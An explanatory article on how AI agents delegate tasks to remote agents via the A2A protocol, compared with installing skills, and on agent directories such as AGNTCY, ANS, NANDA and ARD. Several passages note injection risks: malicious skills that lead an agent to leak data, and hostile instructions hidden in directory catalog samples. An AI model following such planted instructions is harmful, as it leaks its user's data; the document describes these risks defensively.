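# AI Agents That Delegate Tasks to Third-Party Remote Agents Found in Directories

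## Two ways for an agent to gain an ability: installing a skill or calling a remote agent

In delegation between AI agents, one agent (the calling agent) sends a task over a network to a second agent, run by another organisation, and receives the finished work back. The calling agent may never have dealt with the second agent before, and can find it by searching an agent directory, a service that lists agents. Alternatively, the calling agent can download the instructions and code for the job and do it itself.

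An agent, here, is a language model plus a program that lets the model act. The model itself only produces text. The program puts the user's goal into the model's input and looks in the output for an action, such as opening a file or running a command. It carries out the action, adds the result to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the output marks the job as done. *Building agents with Skills* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides such a system into four parts: this loop, a runtime (files and the means to execute code), connections to outside tools, and a library of skills. Anthropic compares an agent without the skills to a mathematical genius who fills in a tax return from first principles, when most people would prefer someone with experience of filing them.

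### What a skill consists of

The smallest installed skill is a folder containing one text file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into the model's input at startup. If a request seems to match a description, the model reads the rest of that file, and it opens other files in the folder only when the task requires them. Loading the skill in stages matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In a later post, Anthropic puts the name and description at about 50 tokens (pieces of text, mostly a little shorter than a word), the main file at about 500, and reference files at 2,000 or more.

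The folder may also hold code. Anthropic's skill for PDF forms includes a script that extracts the form fields from a document, and the agent can run it without loading the script or the PDF into the model's input. Some skills are large, such as one Anthropic mentions that has over 2,500 lines and coordinates several programs for analysing RNA sequences.

Anthropic made the skill format an open standard in December 2025. In *Agent Skills*, the developer Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also heavily under-specified. A skill folder can meet the specification and still contain bad advice.

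A skill consists of files, so people can read it before use and record every change with Git, a version-control tool for code. Instructions in a malicious skill can cause an agent to leak data. Anthropic recommends thoroughly auditing any skill from a less trusted source, especially the software it depends on and any instructions to connect to outside servers.

### Fixed tools and remote agents

A tool call is a request for one defined operation. Agents commonly make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to databases, programs and online services. The agent's program asks a server for its list of tools and receives a name, a description and a schema for each. The schema formally states which inputs the tool accepts. The model selects a tool and fills in the inputs, the program sends the call, and the server returns a result. Model Context Protocol's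 specification page *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather lookup that takes a place name and returns the temperature and conditions. A developer can also publish a schema for the output, and the program should then check each result against it. This check covers only the form of the result, so a wrong temperature passes as long as it is a number.

A remote agent receives a goal and works out the steps. It runs on the servers of an organisation called the provider. In April 2025, Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communicating with such agents. The protocol has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). Drawing on the A2A specification, Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one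 agent delegates work to another.

A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the division of labour with an imaginary car repair shop. A customer's agent reports a rattling noise to the shop's manager agent, which asks for a video. A mechanic agent then reads the car's error codes through an MCP tool and contacts a parts supplier's agent over A2A. That last step is sub-delegation, in which a remote agent passes all or part of its task to another agent. The customer's agent takes no part in that exchange.

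Tools and agents are less distinct than this suggests. The A2A Project describes tools as predictable and often stateless (keeping no memory between calls), and agents as systems that reason and sustain longer exchanges. MCP has since added some support for longer exchanges. Under its July 2026 revision, a tool can answer a call with a request for more input. The maintainers also list an extension called Tasks, which lets a client check on work in progress (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

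The remaining difference between tools and agents is who does the planning. In a tool call, the calling agent's model chooses each step and the tool performs one of them, whereas in delegation the provider's side chooses the steps. Location does not separate the two, because a tool can also run on a stranger's server with its code out of sight. Its developer's description of it may also be false. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) treats all labels that developers attach to tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", as hints that clients must distrust unless they trust the server. A provider could even offer an agent's services as a tool, which the A2A Project itself considers conceivable.

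### Two hundred products, by either route

Suppose a small importer sells 200 household products and must give each a customs code, the number in a government's tariff schedule that determines its import duty. Most are easy to classify, but a bamboo cutting board with a built-in scale could count as kitchenware or as a weighing instrument. The importer has a general-purpose agent and a spreadsheet of the products' descriptions, materials, suppliers and purchase prices.

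The first way is for someone at the firm to download a skill from a public collection. The skill is a folder containing instructions for classifying goods, a copy of the tariff schedule and a script that checks whether a tariff code exists. The script has not run yet, and the firm holds all the files, which anyone there can read or alter.

The agent then works through the spreadsheet, running the script on the firm's own machine. The model probably runs elsewhere, since many firms rent theirs from a company such as Anthropic or Google. If this firm does too, the product descriptions go to that company, as they would on any other task. For the cutting board, the model reads the folder's notes on composite goods and chooses a code. If the firm's accountant doubts the code, she can check which passage the model had in its input, correct the passage and run the job again.

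When the government revises its schedule in January, the agent keeps assigning last year's codes until somebody at the firm replaces the folder. The company that supplies the model can still change the results by updating the model, but the skill's author can change them only if the firm installs a new version or the skill fetches material from a server the author controls.

In the second route, the calling agent searches a directory for an agent that does customs classification and picks an entry. The entry leads to an agent card, a machine-readable document in which the provider states what its agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. The provider can change the card later. The calling agent installs no code, but it must send product data. The remote agent needs the products' materials and uses, but not supplier names or purchase prices. If the calling agent sends the whole spreadsheet,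 the provider will hold a copy of those too.

The provider's machines now do the work, using whatever model and code the provider has installed. The remote agent may send back a question, such as how much of the board's value lies in the scale, and wait for the answer. It may also pass a dozen cleaning products to another company's agent that specialises in chemicals. A third firm then holds some of the data, runs some of the code and can change some of the results, and the importer may never know that this firm was involved.

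The remote agent returns two hundred codes. The accountant can ask for the reasoning behind the cutting board's code, and she receives whatever the remote agent writes in reply. In January the provider loads the new schedule, and the importer does nothing. But the provider could also have swapped its model for a cheaper one the week before, and the importer might not see either change.

### What a provider can supply and a file cannot

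The January update is the clearest advantage of calling a remote agent. A downloaded skill file doesn't update itself, so somebody has to notice when it goes out of date. A remote agent's provider can do that checking once for all its customers.

A remote agent can also use private data that its provider does not want to publish. A customs broker's agent, for example, could draw on ten years of the broker's classification decisions and the authorities' replies without making them public. Such a provider benefits from keeping its agent's workings hidden, which the protocol was designed to allow. A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists among its goals that agents should serve users without access to each other's internal state. Licences and credentials are hard to copy because a professional licence belongs to a particular person or firm and a database login to a subscriber.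 A provider may be able to use them on a caller's behalf but can hardly put them in a public folder.

A skill is a folder, so it cannot contain specialised computing hardware, people or goods. The broker's staff, for example, could examine a photograph of the cutting board or send a sample to a laboratory. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, imagine a restaurant manager's agent with an urgent order for ingredients. It reads the restaurant's own inventory through MCP and gets quotes for price and delivery from suppliers' agents over A2A. A skill could contain good instructions for ordering tomatoes, but the restaurant would still need a supplier that has them in stock.

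Much of this can be done without a remote agent, though. A skill can include instructions for calling an outside service, so the importer's skill could look up rates in a commercial tariff database under the importer's own subscription. The importer's agent would still do the planning and choose which data to send. The case for a remote agent is strongest when the provider will not, or is not allowed to, give callers direct access to the underlying resource, or when the caller mainly lacks the knowledge to use it.

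### FoldRun

Google's FoldRun, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is a real example of a remote agent that takes on delegated work. The main account of it is a promotional post that Google published for A2A's first birthday. Google says a researcher working in Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, or in any other A2A-compliant environment can hand over a protein sequence and carry on with other work. FoldRun then chooses among three prediction models (AlphaFold 2, OpenFold 3 and Boltz-2) to suit the molecule, adjusts settings based on how confident the prediction is, and returns the result.

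Google argues for delegating the job because few developers could easily recreate the set-up. It cites petabyte-scale genetic databases, the need for GPUs (the processors on which such models run) and the work of managing several models through many steps. Google says the alternatives are to chain software interfaces together, which is fragile, or to add specialised skills to one's own agent and hope nothing breaks. The post's outside testimony comes from Richard Hughes of BicycleTx, a design partner that helped shape the product. He says the agent interface made testing and integration much easier. His account is evidence of convenience, though from a partner, and doesn't show whether FoldRun chooses well among the models.

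The remote route seems less necessary in other accounts of FoldRun. The developer JZ3736, in *FoldRun MCP Server*, describes it as open-source software whose full deployment needs costly infrastructure. A laboratory with the money could therefore run it itself. The calls might still use A2A, but no other organisation would do the work, and the laboratory could inspect all the code.

Protein folding is also available as an installed skill. Tessl's *AlphaFold2 (ColabFold runner)* runs AlphaFold 2 with a single command and sends one stage, the search for related protein sequences, to a public server, so the user doesn't need a 2-terabyte database. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, so Google's figure is far larger. The two figures may cover different databases, but the gap is a reason not to treat Google's as the minimum storage needed to fold a protein. According to the skill's text, which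 also lists alternative models, AlphaFold 2 does not handle ligands (molecules that bind to a protein) or nucleic acids. Anyone can therefore read the skill's instructions for choosing a model, whereas FoldRun makes that choice on the remote side. NVIDIA, the chip maker, describes a third set-up, in which Anthropic's workbench for scientists launches and calls folding models on a machine with a GPU, or on a rented GPU elsewhere.

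FoldRun mostly adds computing, upkeep and a ready-made procedure. These can be worth paying for, but they add less than the broker's unpublished decisions would, because a determined user could assemble something similar.

### The two routes compared

The ability gained therefore depends on whether the user could have copied or rented the underlying resource. Calling a remote agent also means being able to inspect less. A user can read a skill's instructions, even if the model that follows them remains hard to interpret. The caller of a remote agent gets a card, status updates on the task and a result, while the agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden, as Ghumare puts it.

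The importer could test either route on 20 products that already have official rulings. The skill's score would apply to a particular folder and model, and the firm could keep the folder fixed and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The remote agent's score would apply only to the service as it was on the day of the test. Establishing what the calling agent itself can do is harder. An evaluator can work through the skills on its disk, but the remote agents it can call depend on what the directories list that week.

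The two routes also differ in accountability. If the cutting board's code turns out to be wrong, an importer that installed a skill still has the files it chose, the model it rented and perhaps a log of the run on its own machine. If the importer called a remote agent instead, a provider it found through a directory made the decision, possibly relying on another company that the importer never chose. The importer's name is still on the customs declaration, but its only record of the decision may be a list of 200 codes.

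## The Agent2Agent protocol, from published card to finished task

The importer's agent is going to hand the job of classifying 200 products to a remote agent. Ghumare's guide to version 1.0 of A2A lists the four kinds of object it will deal with. The agent card describes the remote agent. A message carries text, files or data in either direction. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a current state, and an artifact is what the task produces. The protocol fixes the format of these objects and the rules of the exchange, but covers much less of the earlier step of finding a card.

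### Three ways to obtain a card

A provider can publish its card at a well-known address, /.well-known/agent-card.json, which is the same path on every domain. A caller that knows the broker's domain adds this path to it and downloads the file. (Guides from early 2025 use the file's old name, agent.json, which the project changed that July.) The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* recommends this method for public agents and points out that a caller then only has to find the agent's domain. The method therefore helps an importer that already has a broker in mind, or a crawler that checks many domains, but not an importer looking for any competent broker.

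That importer needs an agent directory, which the project calls a "curated registry". An intermediary collects cards and answers queries, such as a request for agents that generate images and support streaming. It can also decide which agents to admit and which callers may see them. A2A doesn't specify how providers register with a directory or define a standard interface for searching one. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, an explainer from November 2026 (Rijo, 2026), confirms that the specification still has no such interface. A developer who wants an agent to search three directories may therefore have to write three pieces of code. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists "consolidation of efforts for registry" on the protocol's roadmap.

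With direct configuration, someone writes the card or its address into the calling agent's settings. The A2A Project considers this suitable for fixed relationships and testing, but notes that a change to the card may mean changing the settings too. Of the three methods, this is the closest to installing a skill, because a person chooses the source in advance. However, the provider can still replace the software behind a configured address.

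### A card for the customs-code agent

A card is a JSON document, a text file of named fields and values that programs can read. The customs broker's card might look like this (a real one would give the web addresses in full, with their https prefix):

```json
{
  "name": "Customs Code Agent",
  "description": "Assigns import tariff codes to household goods.",
  "version": "3.2.0",
  "provider": {
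    "organization": "Example Customs Brokers",
    "url": "broker.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "broker.example:443",
      "protocolBinding": "GRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    },
    {
      "url": "broker.example/a2a/rest",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
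  "securitySchemes": {
    "customerKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key" }
    }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [
    { "schemes": { "customerKey": { "list": [] } } }
  ],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "text/csv"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/csv"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "classify-goods",
      "name": "Classify goods",
      "description": "Returns one tariff code per product, with a reason.",
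      "tags": ["customs", "tariff"],
      "examples": ["Classify the 200 products in this table."]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `name` and `description` introduce the agent to people and to other agents' models. The `version` is the agent's own version number, separate from the protocol's. The provider assigns it, so an unchanged number doesn't guarantee that the model is the same. The `provider` field names the organisation that runs the agent. It is optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, so a card can be valid without naming anyone responsible for the work.

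Each entry under `supportedInterfaces` gives an address, a protocol version and a binding, which is a way of encoding the calls. Of the three standard bindings, HTTP+JSON uses ordinary web requests, JSON-RPC wraps each call in a JSON object that names the operation, and gRPC uses a compact binary format. The provider lists its preferred interface first.

Under `capabilities`, the broker declares that its server can stream updates but can't send push notifications. If a caller asks for push notifications anyway, the server must return a specific error.

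The `securitySchemes` field describes how callers can log in, and `securityRequirements` states which of those schemes they must use. The broker requires a key in the X-API-Key request header. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the version 1 data types, also lets a provider ask for the key in a cookie or the query part of the address. The card doesn't contain the key. The empty `list` is for permissions, which some other login schemes use.

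The two `default...Modes` fields give the formats that the agent accepts and returns, here plain text and CSV, a simple table format.

Finally, `skills` lists the jobs the remote agent offers. These have little in common with installed skills except the name. Each needs an identifier, a name, a description and tags, and the provider can add example requests. Ghumare notes that a calling agent relies on this field when deciding whether to send work, and he compares the examples to product copy. The importer has only the broker's description to go on, whereas an installed skill comes with a folder that anyone can read to check its description.

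The required and optional fields listed on specification.website don't cover the model behind the agent, the price of a task, or the other companies that might receive part of it. The specification allows extensions, so a provider could add these facts, but a caller can't count on finding them. Version 1.0 lets a provider sign its card cryptographically, as evidence of who published it.

### Choosing an interface and logging in

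The calling agent's software goes down the list of interfaces and takes the first one it can use. If the importer's software can't use gRPC, it skips the first entry and picks HTTP+JSON. It loses no features, because the specification requires all three bindings to be functionally equivalent.

Each request should also carry a header with the protocol version. Ghumare warns that a server must read a missing header as version 0.3, not as the latest version. A server that doesn't support the request's version returns an error. A provider that wants to serve older callers can list its interfaces again, labelled 0.3.

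Then the importer has to log in. Rijo lists five kinds of login scheme: API keys, HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS, in which both machines present certificates. Google A2A's specification of May 2025, which predates version 1.0, required the server to authenticate every incoming request by the method declared on its card. The project encourages callers to obtain their credentials outside the protocol. Even if the importer finds the broker's agent automatically, it probably has to open an account with the broker and store the key before the first call.

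A caller that has logged in can request an extended card, which may contain more than the public one. The broker might use it to show certain services only to its customers. An evaluator who checked only public cards to learn what the importer's agent could obtain would miss those services.

### From message to artifact

The importer's agent now sends a message with its own identifier, a role that marks it as coming from the user's side, and one or more parts, each holding text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. One part contains the instruction. Another contains the product table, which lists each product's materials and uses but not its supplier or purchase price.

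For a trivial request, the remote agent can reply with a message. For 200 products, it would normally create a task and return the task's identifier and a context identifier, which groups related tasks into one conversation.

Sources differ on how long the caller waits for this reply. The A2A Project's specification, in its entry for the operation, requires the server to return immediately, even if work on the task continues. Ghumare writes that the call blocks by default until the task finishes or needs something, unless the caller sets the `returnImmediately` option. He attributes many timeouts on long jobs to this default. A developer can set the option explicitly to avoid relying on the default.

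A task has one of nine states:

| State | Type | In the customs example |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | Active | The broker's server has the request but hasn't begun |
| WORKING | Active | The remote agent is classifying products |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | Interrupted | The remote agent has a question about the cutting board |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | Interrupted | It needs a login to another system |
| COMPLETED | Terminal | The codes are ready |
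| FAILED | Terminal | An error ended the work |
| CANCELED | Terminal | The importer's agent called the job off |
| REJECTED | Terminal | The broker's agent declined the job |
| UNSPECIFIED | Placeholder | None: the data format needs a default value |

The calling agent can follow the task by polling, which means asking for its state at intervals, or by keeping a connection open while the server streams each change. Some providers also support webhooks, where the server sends updates to an address the caller has registered. The broker's card rules out webhooks, so the importer's agent opens a stream. If the connection drops, the agent can subscribe again, and the server must first send the task's current state so that the agent catches up. Version 1.0 also added an operation that lists a caller's tasks. Ghumare points out that before this, a client that lost its task identifiers could not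 recover the work.

The remote agent sets the task to INPUT_REQUIRED to ask its question about the value of the cutting board's scale. The calling agent replies with a message that carries the same task identifier, and the work resumes. But the calling agent had deliberately left out the purchase prices, and an honest answer depends on them. Before replying, it has to decide, or ask someone at the firm, whether to disclose a price. An importer that checks its data only before the first message would miss this later disclosure.

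AUTH_REQUIRED raises the same problem with more at stake. The May 2025 specification describes it as the state for a task that needs extra credentials for a different system, such as a tool the remote agent uses on the user's behalf. For example, the broker's agent might ask for access to the importer's account with the customs authority.

If the broker's agent passes the work on the cleaning products to a chemicals specialist, the importer's agent sees no change in the task's status. None of the nine states marks sub-delegation, so the task can stay at WORKING whether the broker's own model is processing it or another company has the data.

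When the job is done, the server delivers an artifact, which consists of parts just as a message does. In this example, the artifact is a table with 200 codes and a reason for each. The provider's server then sets the state to COMPLETED and closes the stream. The importer can see from this state that the provider considers the work finished, but the protocol has no step that checks whether the codes are right.

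If the accountant disputes a code, the calling agent can't reopen the task, because a task in a terminal state accepts no more messages. It has to start a new task, but it can reuse the context identifier to continue the conversation. It can also request the old task's message history, but the specification lets the server return fewer messages than requested, so an importer that wants a full record should store its own copy. A request to cancel a task may also fail, because the server only has to attempt the cancellation and some tasks can't be cancelled at certain stages.

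### Why the designers treat the remote agent as opaque

By design, a caller can go through all these steps without learning how the remote agent works. The A2A Project's specification includes "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, which means two agents can work together using only what their cards advertise and what they send each other. Neither provider has to reveal its agent's reasoning, plans or how its tools work.

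The main reason the project gives is interoperability. Companies build agents with different frameworks and programming languages, and a protocol that relied on one kind of memory or planning would exclude most of them. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that engineers previously had to write new integration code for every pair of agents. With A2A, each side needs to handle only cards, messages, tasks and artifacts. A provider can then rebuild everything behind its server without breaking its callers' software.

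The A2A Project's introductory page, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, gives a second aim, which is for agents to collaborate "as agents, not just as tools". A remote agent can ask questions, work for hours and change its approach partway through. If the importer's agent had to inspect and approve every step, it would be doing much of the planning it was meant to delegate.

These are good reasons not to require agents to share their internals, but weaker reasons for leaving disclosure out of the standard card, since an optional field for the model or for sub-delegates wouldn't make an agent any harder to call. The broker also has a commercial reason for opacity, because it wants to protect its unpublished decisions, but that reason applies less to the name of the model.

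Opacity can cause trouble even when nobody has a secret to protect. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes an assistant at Eon, a cloud data company. Eon's engineers had to move three of the assistant's specialist agents out of the main program and connect to them through A2A. They found that the protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance (information about where an answer came from) for a second person to check the answer. Schifter writes that they would choose A2A again, but Eon ran the agents on both sides and could change either. The importer's accountant has much the same need to check an answer, but she would have to persuade the broker to change its agent.

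### From a Google project to a shared standard

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and cited more than 50 technology partners. In June it transferred the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's rival standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A that August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. By November, according to Rijo, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

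The project moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which was formed in December 2025, according to Axios. The Linux Foundation hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, so A2A remained under the same parent organization. The argument for neutral governance is that the protocol's partners include direct competitors, who would be reluctant to depend on a standard that one of them controlled. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) adds that the arrangement protects users from a single vendor's constraints.

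This governance covers the protocol, not the agents that use it. Rijo notes that A2A has no central operator. If the broker's agent assigns a wrong code, the importer can complain to the broker, but the foundation has no part in the transaction.

### What the adoption figures count

More than 150 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft and Salesforce, support the protocol, according to a Linux Foundation press release of April 2026. That is three times the number at launch. The release doesn't define support, so a company could perhaps qualify just by endorsing the standard. It mentions live deployments in several industries but doesn't give the number of deployments or calls. In August, both the Agentic AI Foundation and the A2A project's blog still gave the figure as over 150, so either growth had slowed or nobody had updated the count.

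*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue page on the site APIs.io, listed 421 providers with cards and 2,667 skills in September 2026. APIs.io tested the cards against version 1.0 and classed 258 providers as conformant. Another 124 failed a structural check, and 36 still had their card at the old agent.json path, which current clients don't check. The remaining three are unexplained. APIs.io concludes that the format is fragmenting faster than it is spreading.

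But the test looks faulty. APIs.io fails cards that use a field called `supportedInterfaces`, claiming that the specification calls it `additionalInterfaces`. Version 1.0 requires `supportedInterfaces`, as Ghumare's guide and Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference page both show. APIs.io also expects `protocolVersion` on the card itself, whereas version 1.0 puts it inside each interface entry. The customs-code card would probably fail this test, although it follows the current format. Many of the 258 may be in the older 0.3 format, since ten of the first 14 cards on the conformant list are labeled 0.3.

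Cards that use an older version of the protocol aren't necessarily abandoned. The project's JavaScript library reached version 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification, so some providers had little time to switch. *A2A Protocol*, documentation from the agent-hosting company Vectara, describes a version 0.3 card at the well-known address. The total of 421 is therefore more informative than the split between versions. But it covers only providers in APIs.io's network, and a published card doesn't prove that the agent behind it works or that anyone calls it.

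The lowest figure, "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it", comes from the caption of the main picture in Rijo's explainer. The caption doesn't include a list of the firms or a definition of use, so the figure can't serve as an adoption rate. The firms could be from the advertising industry, which Rijo's site, PPC Land, covers, but this is a guess. The figure also doesn't contradict the Linux Foundation's, since more than 150 organisations could support the standard even if most of these 22 firms didn't use it.

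### Use within a company and calls to strangers

These figures don't separate agents that work for the same company from agents that have never dealt with each other, and only the second kind resembles the importer's case. Eon's three specialists belong to the company that calls them. Rao Surapaneni of Google, speaking in The Information's *Panel Recap*, recommended MCP for a single department with full access to its data and A2A for crossing "silos". Many silos lie between departments of the same firm, and he mentioned employees using A2A internally among its current users.

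Other deployments cross company boundaries, but between partners that know each other. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant in its operating system, with agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is one of the first large apps to take part, so a user can ask Celia to send a WeChat message or start a call. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that these requests need dual authorisation. Celia doesn't search the web for unknown messaging services and give them the user's contacts. Google Cloud and PayPal are working on a system closer to open trade, in which shopping agents and merchants' agents communicate over A2A and a companion protocol authorises the payments.

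The best evidence of agents that offer their services to strangers is in the APIs.io catalogue. Sirenic sells data from French and other European company registers and charges per call. Another entry, Sandbox Contractor Agent, advertises services that start at a tenth of a cent and require no key, so the importer could use them without stopping to sign up. The entry calls them "no-model" services, such as converting files from one data format to another, so a caller who found the agent card would be getting a fixed tool. The catalogue entries give each agent's description, version and number of skills, but not how many calls it has received or from whom.

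## Directories in which agents look for other agents

The importer's agent has 200 products to classify and has not chosen a broker. A directory can search by ability and return a list of candidates for "assign customs codes", or it can look up a known agent by name and return its address and some evidence of who runs it. Both ideas predate language models. Developers tried them around 2000 in UDDI, a public directory of web services, and FIPA, a set of standards for software agents.

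The current projects divide the work differently, and none has become the standard. *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026), a survey by Agent Community, which maintains its own naming scheme, describes separate efforts in April 2026 to supply a starting address, a description, proof of identity and permission to act.

### AGNTCY: searching by skill

AGNTCY is an open-source project under the Linux Foundation. In its Agent Directory Service, organisations run their own nodes instead of relying on a central server. The nodes store records about agents and exchange them with each other. *Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello and Polic, 2026) describes the design.

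Each record follows the Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF), which fixes the fields and much of the vocabulary. The provider picks its agent's skills from a tree of categories. Muscariello and Polic chose a tree because providers use different words for the same ability, such as "sentiment analysis" and "opinion mining", and a keyword search for one would miss the other. The provider can also label the agent's industry and its technical interface, such as A2A. Every search across the network must include a skill because the index depends on skills.

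The customs broker would probably file its agent under text classification, which the draft's example tree places within natural language processing. The industry is harder to choose, because customs work fits two of the labels in the draft's example records, "legal_and_compliance" and "transportation_logistics_mobility". If the broker picks one and the importer's agent searches under the other, the search will miss the broker's agent even though both use the same vocabulary.

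If the labels do match, the lookup goes like this:

1. The importer's node looks up the skill in a distributed hash table, a table spread over many computers in which any of them can work out where an entry is. It gets back one content identifier for each record with that skill.
2. It looks up the industry in the same way and keeps the identifiers that appear in both lists.
3. It looks up each remaining identifier to learn which nodes hold the record.
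4. It downloads the record from one of those nodes and checks it against the identifier.

The identifier is a hash, a short string computed from the record's contents. Changing even one character of the record would change the hash, so the importer can safely download the record from a node it has no reason to trust.

A provider can also sign its record through Sigstore, a system for signing software. The provider logs in with an account at a company such as GitHub or Google and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The signature is evidence of which account published the record and when, but not of the agent's quality. One of the draft's example records includes an accuracy score of 0.94, which a signature would not verify.

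The hash protects an installed skill better than it protects a remote agent. AGNTCY (2026) gives an example record that contains a skill's text and a hash of that text. A user who checks the hash knows that the text is exactly what the author published. The broker's record contains only a description of a service, so its hash would stay the same if the broker replaced the model.

Muscariello and Polic's draft doesn't describe any review of agents before they are listed. A provider needs a node that will accept its record, and the draft leaves content management policies to each node's administrators. An administrator who discovers that a customs agent is fraudulent can presumably delete its record from their own node, but other nodes may have copies.

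The draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. It is not itself a standard, and it expires on 7 January 2027. In November 2026, the home page of AGNTCY's *Agent Directory Service* offered the software for anyone to run and invited organisations to join a testbed, which it described as an "open staging environment". The importer could try out a search there, but it is not yet a working market for customs agents.

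### The Agent Name Service: names with certificates

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as broker.example into a network address. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, propose something similar for agents, with more information in the name. The broker's agent might have this one:

`a2a://customsCode.GoodsClassification.ExampleCustomsBrokers.v3.2.0`

An agent's name contains the protocol, the agent's identifier, its main ability, its provider and its version. The provider can add a label at the end. One of the draft's example names ends in "hipaa", the name of a US health privacy law, but the provider defines this label, so it doesn't prove that the agent complies with the law.

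To list its agent, the broker sends a description of the agent and a certificate request to a registration authority. The authority checks the broker's identity and legal entity against its policies, possibly with a human reviewer. It then obtains a certificate from a certificate authority, a trusted organisation that vouches for the link between a name and a cryptographic key. The broker must renew its registration periodically, and the registration authority checks again that the broker complies.

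The importer's agent sends the name to the service, which finds the matching record. Before returning the address, the service verifies the record's signature and checks that the agent's certificate is valid and has not been revoked. If the broker loses control of its key, the authority can revoke the certificate and remove or flag the entry. The importer can therefore report a fraudulent agent to the authority, provided it trusts the authority to act.

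Huang and colleagues present ANS as a way to find agents by ability, but their lookup procedure starts from a full name and searches for a matching identifier, ability and provider. A caller can add filters for ability only if it already has the name. ANS would therefore help the importer confirm that it has reached Example Customs Brokers, but would do little to help it learn that the broker exists.

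The ANS draft expired in November 2025. Agent Community describes a successor, ANSv2, in which a provider proves control of its internet domain and a public log records the certificates. GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names, has built a registration authority for ANSv2. Agent Community regards this as a public implementation of an unfinished proposal.

### NANDA: a small index and a longer record

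Raskar and colleagues at MIT proposed the NANDA index in 2025. It stores little about each agent, mainly a name, a signature, an expiry time and links to a longer document called AgentFacts. This document gives the agent's addresses and skills, and can include credentials signed by outside parties. An agent can change its server or add a skill by editing its AgentFacts, without changing the index.

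The importer's agent would send the index the name of the broker's agent, check the signature on the short record it gets back and follow a link to the AgentFacts. There it might find an auditor's signed statement about how well the broker's agent performs. It should check that the auditor hasn't withdrawn the statement before it calls the address. The index can also link to a copy of the AgentFacts on someone else's server, so that the broker doesn't learn who is looking up its agent.

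An auditor's statement comes closest, of the checks in these three designs, to evidence about the quality of the work. Its value depends on how the auditor tested the agent and whether the broker has changed the agent since. A NANDA lookup also starts from a name, so searching by ability requires another service that has collected AgentFacts. Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, objects that NANDA doesn't specify the format of those names, though he is proposing a rival format. NANDA began as a research design, and the claims about its speed and revocation are design goals until someone measures them in a public service.

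### ARD: publishing on the provider's own domain

Eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft and GitHub, released a draft of the Agentic Resource Discovery specification (ARD) on 17 June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*. A provider puts a catalog file on its own website instead of submitting its agent to a directory, and any number of directories can collect the file. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the way search engines find web pages.

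The broker's catalog entry would contain a name, a type (here, an A2A agent card), a link to the card and an identifier that includes the broker's domain. It should also contain two to five sample requests, such as "Which tariff code applies to a bamboo cutting board with a scale?" A directory reads the catalog file and checks where it came from. According to the Agent Finder project's guide for developers, a directory must reject an entry for google.com that it finds on untrusted.com, unless cryptographic evidence supports the claim.

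The directory can then convert the sample requests into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. When the importer's agent describes its task in ordinary language, the directory converts that description too and ranks the entries by how well they match, so the importer doesn't have to guess whether the broker chose "legal" or "logistics". But the broker writes its own samples, so a mediocre agent with well-chosen samples could rank above a better one. Because the samples are free text, they can also contain hostile instructions.

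Each result has a relevance score of up to 100. Bu and colleagues forbid callers to treat this score as a rating of trust or safety. An entry can link to evidence of trustworthiness, such as a security audit, but the caller has to verify that evidence separately.

AGNTCY's directory now implements ARD by converting its own records into catalog entries. In June, its web interface could list entries but didn't yet offer ARD's ranked search. AGNTCY also published a simplified sample program that requests the list, checks each record's signature and uses the first entry that passes and runs without an error. If the check on the publisher's name fails, the program prints a warning and continues. A developer who copied this code could send the importer's products to whichever signed agent came first in the list.

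If the sample program finds an A2A card, it calls the remote agent, and if it finds a skill, it downloads the instructions and follows them. A firm that wants to allow only one of these has to filter the results by type.

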